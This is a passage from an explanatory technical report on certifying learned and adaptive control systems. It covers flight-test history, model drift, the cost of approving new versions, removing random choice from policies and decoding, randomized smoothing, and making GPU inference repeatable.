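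In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) report tests with the frozen stabilator in which pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, a task that demands precise control, with and without the network's adaptation. With adaptation, the pitch response generally improved, but the pilots also experienced a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which a pilot's corrections are slightly out of step with the aircraft's motion and make its swings larger.

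This is a better comparison than one between the two generations of networks, because the 2003 networks never controlled the aircraft. It shows that learning in flight can restore some of what a failure takes away, but can also introduce a hazard. The pilot also adapts to a damaged aircraft, and an aircraft whose controller changes during that process may be harder to fly than one whose controller behaves badly but consistently.

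The conditions were also favourable, because the team knew which failures were coming and the pilot could return to the standard controller. A few such flights can show that the idea works, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it would cause a disaster less than once in a billion hours.

### The X-15 accident

An earlier adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96, played a part in a fatal accident involving the third X-15, an American rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space. In thin air the aircraft's control surfaces had little effect, so the controller needed a high gain, making large corrections for small errors, but the same gain would have made the aircraft oscillate in dense air. The MH-96 therefore adjusted the gain by itself. It raised the gain until it detected the start of an oscillation, then reduced it slightly.

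On 15 November 1967, Michael Adams flew the X-15 to 266,000 feet. An electrical disturbance affected the controls during the climb. The aircraft drifted off its intended heading and, at about 230,000 feet, entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. There was no recommended technique for recovering an X-15 from a spin, but the aircraft came out of it at about 118,000 feet, upside down and diving.

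Adams might still have been able to pull out, but the MH-96 then began to oscillate, which kept it from lowering its gain as the air grew denser. The aircraft pitched up and down more and more violently and broke apart near 65,000 feet, killing Adams.

The accident board attributed the loss of control to distraction, misreading of an instrument and possible vertigo, with the electrical disturbance adding to the pilot's workload. The adaptive controller did not start the accident, but its failure to adapt removed a chance of recovery. Its success on the aircraft's 64 earlier flights was evidence only about the conditions of those flights, which did not include a dive after a hypersonic spin.

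The MH-96 contained no neural network and learned nothing from data, so the accident is weak evidence about modern methods. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) reconsiders the case using adaptive methods with mathematical proofs of stability. Such proofs address a weakness of the MH-96, whose designers relied instead on a plausible rule and flight experience. However, a proof applies only while its assumptions about the aircraft hold, and severe damage can violate them.

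### Adapting without learning

Most aircraft handle changes in speed and altitude by gain scheduling. Engineers work out gains in advance for many flight conditions, and the controller selects or interpolates between them as conditions change. The controller adapts to thin air without learning, and engineers can check every stored gain before flight. But they have to anticipate the conditions, and an aircraft can be damaged in more ways than they can list.

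A fixed neural network with a memory may cover more conditions. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot in simulation with many different loads and ground surfaces. One network chose the robot's movements, while another estimated the current conditions from the robot's recent movements. The robot then adjusted to unfamiliar ground in a fraction of a second, with the parameters of both networks fixed.

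This weakens the claim that a fixed model must give up adaptation. Developers can train a model to adapt, then freeze its rule for adapting. Certifying it would still be difficult, because testers would have to examine how its memory develops over long sequences, and its estimates might be poor for damage unlike anything in training. But unlike aircraft that have each rewritten their own weights, every aircraft would start with the same model, and resetting the memory would return the model to a known state.

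### What the FAA's study of adaptive systems found

The FAA commissioned *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) to examine whether its software rules could accommodate adaptive systems. NASA first reviewed the technology, and Honeywell then examined how the rules would apply. The study defines an adaptive system as one that changes its behaviour through active feedback when the system or its surroundings change.

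Wilkinson and colleagues traced the central conflict to when evidence becomes available. Safety assurance assumes that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before a system operates, but some of an adaptive system's behaviour is determined only after it starts operating. They noted that industrial plants and missiles already used adaptive systems effectively, but civil aviation did not.

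Honeywell's team did not conclude that approval was impossible. Adaptive systems vary so much that it is extremely difficult to say how DO-178C applies to them in general, but the question is manageable for a specific design. The team therefore assessed how adaptation in one example controller affected each of the standard's objectives, and proposed additional objectives for the system as a whole.

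When requirements are set at system level, the developer doesn't need to predict every future value of a controller's weights, as long as they can show that the aircraft will remain stable and respond quickly enough whatever those values become. For example, a requirement might limit how far the nose can swing after a control surface jams and how long the controller can take to bring it back. The developer can then use analysis and tests to check that the aircraft stays within those limits.

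The requirement may be hard to write, however. Engineers would have to decide which kinds of damage the controller must handle, how much worse the aircraft may fly while it learns, and when it should stop adapting. They can skip some of these decisions for a conventional controller because nobody expects it to handle such damage. The study thus supports the FAA's caution about learning AI as a category, but it also suggests that a narrow adaptive function could be approved sooner than a general learner.

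### How fixed models go out of date

A model that has stopped learning keeps giving the same output for the same input, even if the world changes. Medicine provides better evidence of the consequences than aviation does, because hospitals have used predictive models for longer and often find out later what happened to each patient.

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) trained seven types of model on one year of admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on the next nine years. The models remained good at ranking patients by their risk of kidney injury, but they increasingly overestimated that risk. Neural networks and random forests (which combine many decision trees) kept giving accurate estimates for more patients than the regression models did.

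The type of decline therefore matters. A hospital that uses the model to decide which ten patients a specialist should visit first may notice little change, but one that treats everyone whose estimated risk exceeds 20% will treat more and more patients unnecessarily. Adjusting the estimates may solve this without retraining the whole model, although the adjustment would still change an approved product.

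Decline is also common outside medicine. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) tested four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather. Performance deteriorated over time in 91% of cases. Some models worsened gradually, while others performed well for a long time and then failed abruptly. A developer who assumes a steady decline could therefore schedule the next update too late.

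These results do not show how quickly a model's performance would decline in aviation. A network that reads standard signs should decline more slowly than one that predicts illness, because hospitals' patients, treatments and records change all the time. A model that predicts traffic delays might decline faster than either. EASA advises authorities to ask how an operator will detect declining performance and changes in the data, which is sensible because the decline depends so much on the task.

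Learning in service would not always prevent it either. Suppose a model warns that a patient is at high risk, doctors treat the patient early, and no injury follows. An adaptive model updated only on the outcome may learn to rate similar patients as safe and stop giving the warning. A fixed model avoids this error until its developer retrains it on the same records, when people at least have a chance to notice the problem.

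### The price of a new version

Developers usually replace an ageing model with a new one, and how much this helps depends on how soon the new model enters service. Suppose a model errs on 2% of inputs when its training data are fresh, and its error rate grows by 0.5 percentage points a month. The developer trains a new version every 12 months, and each takes 6 months to approve.

Each version is already 6 months old when it enters service and 18 months old when the next one replaces it. Its average age in service is therefore 12 months, and its average error rate is 8%. In general, if *e* is the initial error rate, *r* the monthly growth, *A* the approval time and *T* the interval between versions:

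average error = e + r · (A + T/2)

If the developer halves both the interval and the approval time, the average age falls to 6 months and the average error rate to 5%. The worst error rate, just before each replacement, falls from 11% to 6.5%. Cutting the approval time by a month reduces the average error rate by 0.5 percentage points, twice as much as cutting the interval by a month, because the approval delay adds to a version's age throughout its time in service.

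Faster updates also mean more approvals, though not every software change needs a new application. The regulator's fee is the easiest part of an approval's cost to find. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, charged a standard fee of $24,335 in its 2025 financial year for a 510(k), the application for a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A major design or software change to a high-risk device could require a "180-day supplement", with a standard fee of $81,117. The FDA aims to decide 95% of 510(k) applications within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company to answer questions.

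Collecting the evidence probably costs more than the fee in many cases. Even a small correction to a network can change most of its weights, so engineers can't test only a few changed lines, as they often can with conventional code. They may also need new test data, because scores on a test set gradually become too high when engineers repeatedly use it to choose between versions. Pai's No Entry sign detector needs more than 26,000 test images. At one minute per image, labelling a new set would take about 440 hours, not including time to check the labels or investigate errors.

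Some of the work can be reused. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA's agreement with Collins Aerospace on the altitude adviser applies under several of the agency's equipment standards, and a later version could presumably use the same method with new results. A manufacturer that sells in both the United States and Europe may still have to prepare evidence twice if the regulators do not align their requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the added cost could make learned components uneconomic, but give no figure.

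The FAA acknowledges that the need for assurance limits how often developers can update a model, and it wants sufficient and proportionate methods for handling revisions. For example, a developer could agree with the regulator in advance on which changes it may make and how it will test them. Until such arrangements become routine in aviation, a fixed model suits tasks that change slowly much better than tasks that change within a few months.

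## Removing random choice from decisions

A model with fixed weights can still choose actions at random, but developers can usually remove the random draw with a small change to the software. If the model chooses from a list of actions, such as turning left or right, the software takes the most probable one, called the greedy choice. If the action is a quantity, such as a rudder angle, the software takes the average of the model's probability distribution. The weights stay the same, and the same observation now always leads to the same action.

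Most of the randomness is there for training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and it must sometimes try actions that look poor to find out whether they are. It no longer needs to do this once training ends. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) describes switching off the randomness after training as common practice, because random controllers typically fall short of industry's standards for reliability, safety and traceability.

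### What the switch can change

The deterministic version is a different policy from the trained one, and it can perform better or worse. Suppose a drone has an obstacle directly ahead, and its policy steers 30 degrees left half the time and 30 degrees right the other half. Both turns are safe, but averaging them sends the drone straight into the obstacle. Taking the most probable action avoids this, but if the policy gives 51% to left and 49% to right, the drone will always turn left, even if the difference is an accident of training.

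Montenegro and colleagues calculated how much the switch can cost when the randomness is simple noise added to a deterministic action. Let σ be the size of the noise, *d* the number of quantities the policy controls, and *L* a constant that measures how strongly the total reward responds to small changes in the actions. If training finds the best noisy policy, then after the noise is gone:

shortfall from the best deterministic policy ≤ 2 · L · σ · √d

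With the same *L*, the limit on the loss is twice as high for a controller that moves four surfaces as for one that moves a single surface. Halving the noise halves the limit but slows training. In the paper's analysis, the number of training samples that guarantees a given accuracy rises by a factor of 4 or 16, depending on the assumptions. The paper also constructs a case in which the loss is at least 0.28 · L · σ · √d, so no general limit could be more than about seven times tighter than this one.

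The theorem requires that a small change in action never makes the total reward jump. A drone passing close to an obstacle may not meet that condition, since a one-degree change in steering can cause a collision.

*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to tasks that limit quantities such as engine wear. Switching off the noise can raise or lower each of these quantities by up to L · σ · √d. A policy that just met a limit during training may therefore exceed it once deterministic, so engineers have to check the limits again.

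### When randomness is unnecessary

Theorists describe such tasks as Markov decision processes. At each step the system is in a state *s* and takes an action *a*. It receives a reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state *s′* with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the present state and action. The task is fully observed if the policy receives the state itself as its input. When rewards are discounted, a reward received *t* steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. The aim is to maximize the expected total.

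If the states and actions are finite in number, some deterministic policy that looks only at the current state is optimal. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, take this as an established result, and the reason is short. The best achievable value V of each state satisfies:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ], summed over s′

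A random choice between actions is worth the weighted average of the bracketed values, so it cannot be worth more than the largest of them. If turning left is worth 10 and turning right is worth 8, tossing a fair coin is worth 9. If both are worth 10, the policy can always turn left without losing value.

The theorem guarantees that a good deterministic policy exists, but developers may not get one by taking the most probable action of a partly trained policy.

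### Two cells that look alike

Randomness can help when a policy cannot tell two states apart. For example, suppose a corridor has three cells, with a goal in the middle and a wall at each end. A robot starts in the left or right cell with equal probability, and its sensors give the same reading in both. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. With γ = 0.9, success on the first move counts as 1, on the second as 0.9, and so on.

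A deterministic rule without memory has to make the same move every time. "Always go right" succeeds at once from the left cell and pushes against the wall forever from the right cell, so it averages 0.5. A robot that tosses a fair coin before each move has an average value V given by:

V = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V, so V = 0.5 / 0.55 ≈ 0.91

A robot that goes right first, and left if that fails, earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. This rule is also deterministic, and it does better than flipping a coin because it never repeats a failed move. The poor result of 0.5 comes from combining determinism with a lack of memory.

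The gap can be much larger. Singh and colleagues describe two states that look the same. Action A is right in one and action B in the other, and each right action moves the system to the other state. Suppose a right action earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns −1, and γ is again 0.9. The best deterministic policy without memory is right once and wrong every time after that, for a total of −8. Choosing by a fair coin flip averages 0. Alternating between A and B earns at least 8, and a policy that could see the true state would earn 10.

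Memory can therefore replace randomness, but testers then have to cover the stored state. One remembered bit doubles the number of combinations of input and state, and 20 bits multiply it by about a million. The software must also set and clear each bit at the right time. In the corridor, a bit left over from an earlier run does no harm, because the robot just tries left first. A flight controller that still had a fault on record long after its repair might respond badly to a healthy aircraft.

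Better sensing may be simpler to verify. If a sensor could distinguish the two cells, a deterministic rule with no memory would earn the full reward of 1. Developers with neither option must look for a good memoryless policy, and finding the best one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a practical time. *Learning Policies with External Memory* attributes that result to Michael Littman but notes that memoryless policies perform fairly well on many such tasks.

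### Average limits

Randomness can also help a system meet a limit on an average. Suppose a delivery drone has two routes to the same customer. The fast one takes 10 minutes and disturbs 80 households, while the slow one takes 20 minutes and disturbs 40. The operator's permit allows the drone to disturb an average of 60 households per flight. Always flying the fast route breaks the limit, and always flying the slow one meets it but takes 20 minutes. Choosing the route by tossing a fair coin before each flight meets the limit exactly and takes 15 minutes on average.

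This is a simple case of a constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent maximises one reward subject to limits on others. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), which draws on Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject, explains that at least one optimal policy uses only the current state, but that it may have to choose actions at random. The best deterministic policy that uses only the current state can be far worse.

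Such a policy needs very little randomness, however. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) proves that with *K* limits on long-run average costs, a policy never needs to randomise in more than *K* states. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and that every deterministic policy settles into a single recurring set of states. A system with one such limit thus needs a random draw in at most one state, and testers could concentrate their repeated trials there.

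The drone could also avoid the coin toss by alternating between the routes, which requires one bit of memory. Or it could take the fast route whenever the wind is stronger than its median. That rule is deterministic and needs no memory, because the wind itself varies. The same idea helps explain why deterministic policies are sufficient in constrained problems with continuous states and actions. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) relies on this result. However, the drone's route would still look as random as a coin toss to a resident who can't measure the wind.

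Limiting an average is often not enough for safety. A car that needs 40 litres of fuel on half its trips and 60 on the other half averages 50 litres, but with a 50-litre tank it runs out on half its trips. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, also studies limits that must hold on every run, or at every moment of a run. The best random policy under an average limit is easy to compute, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard. McMahan's algorithm finds close-to-optimal deterministic policies in practical time for any one of these kinds of limit, but not for several at once.

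### Opponents who adapt

A player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors will soon lose to an opponent who plays paper. Choosing each option with probability one third leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. Using memory to vary the moves is a poor substitute for randomness, because an opponent can learn a fixed sequence of moves as well as a fixed move.

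A military aircraft evading a missile might need this kind of unpredictability, but civil aircraft seldom do, because their pilots rely on being able to predict each other's actions.

Developers who keep a random draw can still make it possible to replay. *Retriever* (2026), which describes a software framework for robots, treats a random policy as a deterministic function with an extra input:

action = f(observation, noise)

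The framework records the seeds or the random numbers. An opponent who does not know the seed still cannot predict the next move. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* accepts that controlled random numbers help with reproducibility, but describes randomisation as "too hard to sell" in many applications. A passenger injured because of a random choice may not be satisfied by proof that engineers can reproduce that choice.

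### Trained policies with and without the draw

In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) measured the effect of this switch on policies trained to play ProcGen, a set of simple video games that generate new levels automatically. Keshari trained six policies on each of eight games, using 200 levels per game, and tested them on 100 levels outside the training set. Each policy played first by sampling actions from its probabilities and then by always taking the most probable action. The table gives average scores for five of the games, with the score of purely random play for comparison.

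| Game | Random play | Trained policy, random draw | Trained policy, most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| Coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In Miner, removing the random draw lowered the scores of all six policies from five times that of random play to below it. In Fruitbot, it improved all six. In Starpilot, where the policies were the least random to begin with, the difference was within the noise.

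The greedy version probably does poorly in Miner because it gets stuck in a loop, like the robot pushing against the wall, while a random draw eventually breaks the loop. Keshari considers this plausible but did not isolate it as the cause. Another possible cause is that several ProcGen actions have the same effect. In Miner, for example, three actions all move left, so the probability of moving left is split among them, and the greedy version can choose a different action even when moving left is more likely overall. Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. The Miner policies still scored less than random play, which makes this second explanation less likely.

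Theory offers some support for the first explanation. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) argues that unfamiliar conditions act like hidden state, because the policy cannot determine which of the possible environments it is in. In an example with two possible environments, the best deterministic policy without memory repeats the same path and earns about 0.5, whereas a policy that tries both possibilities earns about 1. The theorem about fully observed tasks may therefore hold in training but not in service, even with perfect sensors.

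Keshari's policies were weak because they trained for 8 million steps instead of the usual 25 million, so the results probably overstate how much a well-trained controller would lose without random choice. But even after 25 million steps, the greedy Heist policies still scored less than random play on new levels.

Removing randomness can also improve a robot's performance. Many recent robot policies use diffusion, which starts from a list of random numbers and refines it step by step into a movement. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) improves performance by replacing the random list with one well-chosen constant list, while keeping the trained weights frozen. Developers have to find that list by trying many candidates, so they would need fresh trials to show how well the chosen list performs.

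Published scores may be hard for certifiers to use because they may describe a policy nobody intends to install. Keshari examined the code from twelve ProcGen projects. Eleven tested on new levels, and all eleven chose actions at random when doing so, nine of them without explicitly setting that choice at the point of testing. Other researchers use the average action, as in the tests of *SegDAC* (2025), a method for controlling robots from images. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends evaluating the deployed behaviour directly, because taking the average action is not generally equivalent to sampling. Approval therefore requires choosing the action rule before collecting the evidence.

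### Greedy and sampled text

A language model can choose each token (a word or part of a word) with or without randomness. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that some variation persists even without sampling.

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to starting an answer with "The" and 0.4 to starting with "In". The most probable continuation after "The" has a probability of 0.5, and the most probable after "In" has 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with "The" and produces a text with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, missing one with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also associate greedy decoding with repetitive text.

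Even so, the loss is small or absent in several tests. *EVALOOOP* (2025) had 13 language models write a program, describe it in words, rewrite it from the description, and repeat the cycle until the program failed. The models lasted an average of 6.38 rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026) tested a speech model on text full of repeated words. The model reproduced the text exactly in 11.1% of cases with greedy decoding and 8.3% with sampling, a difference that could be due to chance, since there were only 72 greedy trials for each kind of text. On ordinary text, both methods scored 83.3%.

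*Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (2026) found that greedy decoding scored slightly better than sampling in a model that can fill in words in any order. Median perplexity was 7.54 with greedy decoding and 7.64 with the best sampling setting. Lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to a second language model, so the measure favours greedy decoding, which tends to produce predictable text.

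Removing random choice can make long reasoning worse. NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct*, a guide to a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers, advises developers against greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable token) in that mode because it can cause "performance degradation and endless repetitions". It recommends a temperature of 0.6, which makes probable tokens more likely to be chosen but still allows others.

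Sampling also allows a method called self-consistency, in which the model works through a problem several times with different draws and the software keeps the most common answer. According to *Stochastic CHAOS*, this brings large gains on mathematics benchmarks. A fixed seed could make the whole process repeatable, but ten attempts need ten times the computation of one.

### A guarantee that depends on randomness

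Randomised smoothing uses noise to prove something about a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes such as "sign" and "no sign". The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the majority answer. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) sets out the underlying theorem, which Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019. Let σ be the size of the noise, p₁ the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. The majority answer then stays the same for every change to the image smaller than:

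R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With two classes, the formula simplifies to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁).

The theorem holds because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the vote cannot change much. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and 90% of copies get the answer "sign", then R is 0.64. A change of that size could in the worst case reduce the majority to 50%, but after any smaller change "sign" still gets more than half the votes.

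Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a large network, so the software estimates it from samples and uses a cautious lower bound. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022) gives one in a thousand as a typical probability that the bound is wrong. If σ is 0.5 and every copy gets the same answer, the proven radius is about 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.23 with 1,000, and 1.91 with 100,000. Reducing the permitted probability of error to one in a billion would shrink the radius for 1,000 copies only from about 1.23 to about 1.02.

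Time is a bigger obstacle, and *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls it the method's main weakness. At one millisecond per copy, 1,000 copies take a second, which is nearly all the time Pai's detector has to find a taxiway sign. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) calculates how much of the radius is lost by using a small sample instead of an infinite one, so developers can stop when more copies would add little.

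The guarantee also covers only small changes to the image, and it shows that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. A radius of 0.64 allows one pixel to change a great deal, but if all 10,000 pixels of a small greyscale image change equally, each can change by less than two of its 256 brightness levels. A cloud crossing the sun would change the image far more.

*Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (2022) points out that the ideal smoothed classifier is deterministic, because the true majority for a given image never varies and only the estimate of it is random. Developers could make the estimate repeatable by reusing the same noise, but the stated confidence depends on the noise being independent of the image. Someone who knew the fixed noise could search for an image on which it gives a misleading majority.

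Fully deterministic variants avoid sampling by restricting the model. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* uses models that combine many stumps, each comparing one input with a threshold. These models are simple enough for the software to calculate the exact probability of each answer. The guarantee holds with certainty, covers larger input changes and takes a tiny fraction of the time that sampling does. However, the restriction rules out many classifiers, including the large networks that work best on camera images.

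## Making computation repeatable and on time

A model with fixed weights and no random choice can still give different answers to the same input, because computers round most numbers and a tiny rounding difference can change a decision. An answer must also arrive in time to be useful. Developers can control both rounding and timing, but doing so usually slows the software or limits the size of network they can run.

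### Why the order of additions matters

Computers store most fractions in floating point, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and a separate scale. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, illustrates this with three digits. The sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but a computer that keeps only three digits has to store 1,250. What it loses depends on the order of the additions:

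(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is lost because it is too small to change the huge number. In the second, the huge numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains. The lab shuffled a list of eight numbers 10,000 times, added them up each time, and got 102 different totals.

A neural network adds up hundreds or thousands of products to compute the output of each unit. A graphics processor (GPU) does this quickly by dividing the sum among many small processors and then combining their partial sums. Dividing the sum differently changes the rounding, usually only in the last digits, but this can change a decision when a score is near a threshold. For example, a detector that reports a sign when its score exceeds 0.5 will report one at 0.5000001 but miss it at 0.4999999.

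In a language model the difference spreads, because each token depends on the ones before it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated responses one at a time, then again on a busy server. The two versions of a response often matched for hundreds of tokens, but most pairs diverged almost immediately after the first mismatch.

### What changes the order

Sometimes the order depends on a race between processors. If each processor adds its partial sum to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order can change from one run to the next. Thinking Machines Lab points out that language models hardly ever add numbers this way when generating text, although many engineers blame such races for the variation in the models' output. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result every time.

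The main cause is batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and its software divides the sums in whichever way is fastest for a batch of that size. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. The lab gave a large model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the model always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

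Compilers, the programs that translate source code into a processor's instructions, can also change results. Many processors can multiply two numbers and add a third either in a single step that rounds once or in two steps that each round. With rounding to three significant digits, 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 gives 0.0029 in one step. In two steps, the product 1.5129 is first rounded to 1.51, and the result is 0. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that compilers make this choice differently for different hardware. Some chips also treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while others keep them.

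These effects can change many of a model's responses while barely changing its average score. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 1,319 maths problems at three levels of server load. Its text changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33, but its accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. Those 33 changed answers would matter much more to a certifier trying to reproduce a particular failure than the small change in accuracy suggests.

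Average accuracy can also change. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds the problem especially pronounced in models that write out long reasoning before answering. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites differences of up to nine percentage points in one model's accuracy, depending on batch size and the number and generation of GPUs.

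An aircraft computer that always processes one camera image at a time avoids the batching problem, so the slowdowns described in the next part apply mainly to shared servers. Changing the compiler or processor could still alter a dedicated computer's results.

### Fixing the order

The direct remedy is to divide every sum the same way regardless of load. For example, software adding 1,000 numbers might normally split them into four groups of 250 when four processors are free and two groups of 500 when two are. With a fixed group size of 256, it always splits them into three groups of 256 and one of 232, and adds the subtotals in the same order.

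A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU. It is batch-invariant if its result for one request doesn't depend on the other requests in the batch. Each operation in the network needs a batch-invariant kernel. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the usual kernels with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 answers to the same prompt about Feynman were identical.

With the first version, a server that normally handled 1,000 short requests in 26 seconds took 55 seconds. After the lab improved one kernel, it took 42 seconds, still 62% longer than normal. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reduced the average slowdown to about 34% in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. LMSYS still recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging.

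The loss varies a lot with hardware. Thinking Machines Lab found its matrix multiplication about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard version, but Gond and colleagues measured a gap of 63% on their GPU. They also found that a single request for a deterministic answer can slow down all the others, because the whole batch has to use the slower kernels. With 11 requests running, the server produced 931 tokens a second, but only 415 when one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer.

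Their alternative keeps the fast kernels and checks the result:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the usual way.
2. It recomputes them in a group of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order.
3. It releases the tokens that match.
4. If one doesn't match, it goes back to the last matching token and continues from there.

More than half of the requests never needed to roll back. *LLM-42* saves the most when few requests need deterministic answers, because the others skip the check.

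Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. Results vary because the server switches kernels or changes their settings as the batch changes. Detent tunes those choices to the expected traffic and fixes them before service begins. In tests on two models, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as an ordinary server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. On a smaller model, it also responded faster than *LLM-42*'s method, even when only 2% of requests needed deterministic answers.

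Other developers have reduced the overhead in different ways. *CoRun* (2026) pads each batch so that the kernels always work on the same shape. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes a large Chinese model, reports "minimal performance overhead" from batch-invariant kernels in both training and use. In little more than a year, repeatable answers went from a debugging aid with high overhead to something practical for an ordinary service.

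However, a setting labelled "deterministic" may not deliver what a certifier expects. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of two popular servers. Some configurations passed every test on one model, but all of them failed some tests on another. In one configuration, none of 90 comparisons matched when the server split a long prompt into pieces of different sizes. Qin and colleagues note that these modes may still work as intended, since a kernel can be independent of the batch but still depend on other things the server varies.

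Their own server, Vosti, comes with a machine-checked proof that such choices can't change the output. It passed all 5,488 comparisons, but it is slower than ordinary servers, and the proof for its engine is about 65,000 lines long, for 14,000 lines of working code. The guarantee covers one GPU with a fixed configuration and assumes the compiler is correct. It also covers only repeatability, which doesn't ensure correct answers, since, as Qin and colleagues point out, a server that answered every request with zeros would be deterministic too.

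### Integers and a fixed set of tools

Whole numbers avoid the problem because a computer adds them without error if the total fits in the space available. Many small networks can run on 8-bit integers, which range from −128 to 127. The product of two such numbers is at most 16,384, and a 32-bit total can hold about 2.1 billion, so the computer can add up to 131,071 products exactly, in any order, and few units in a small network need that many. The software still has to round when it converts the total back to 8 bits, but a fixed rounding rule makes that step repeatable.

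Software can also reproduce high-precision arithmetic with integers by splitting each number into several 8-bit pieces. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that this takes several times as much computation, so the method suits checking better than everyday use.

Whichever arithmetic they use, developers of certified equipment also fix the compiler, its settings and the processor, and test the final combination. They may qualify a tool, which means giving the regulator evidence that it is reliable enough for developers to skip some checks on its output. Changing the software or hardware can change the results, but doesn't always. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports an update to NVIDIA's software that left one GPU's outputs unchanged because it contained no new kernels for that chip. Developers can check for changes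 by rerunning stored inputs and comparing every bit of the outputs. Replacing the processor is harder to avoid in the long run, since aircraft often stay in service for decades after a chip goes out of production.

### The price of repeatable training

Repeatable training is not required for approval, but it makes retrained versions easier to compare and lets an auditor confirm that the recorded data and settings produced the network. Without it, the same data can produce a different network every time. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that training a small network 1,000 times gave 1,000 different sets of weights. Making the training deterministic increased the time it took from 0.18 to 0.48 seconds.

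Races between processors affect training more than inference, particularly in attention, the operation that lets a language model relate each token to earlier ones. *DASH* (2026) reports that making attention deterministic can reduce its training throughput by up to 37.9%, and recovers part of the loss by rescheduling the work. *FoldAttention* (2026) uses a sum whose result does not depend on the order of addition, and brings a complete deterministic training step for a billion-parameter model to within 0.5% of the usual time.

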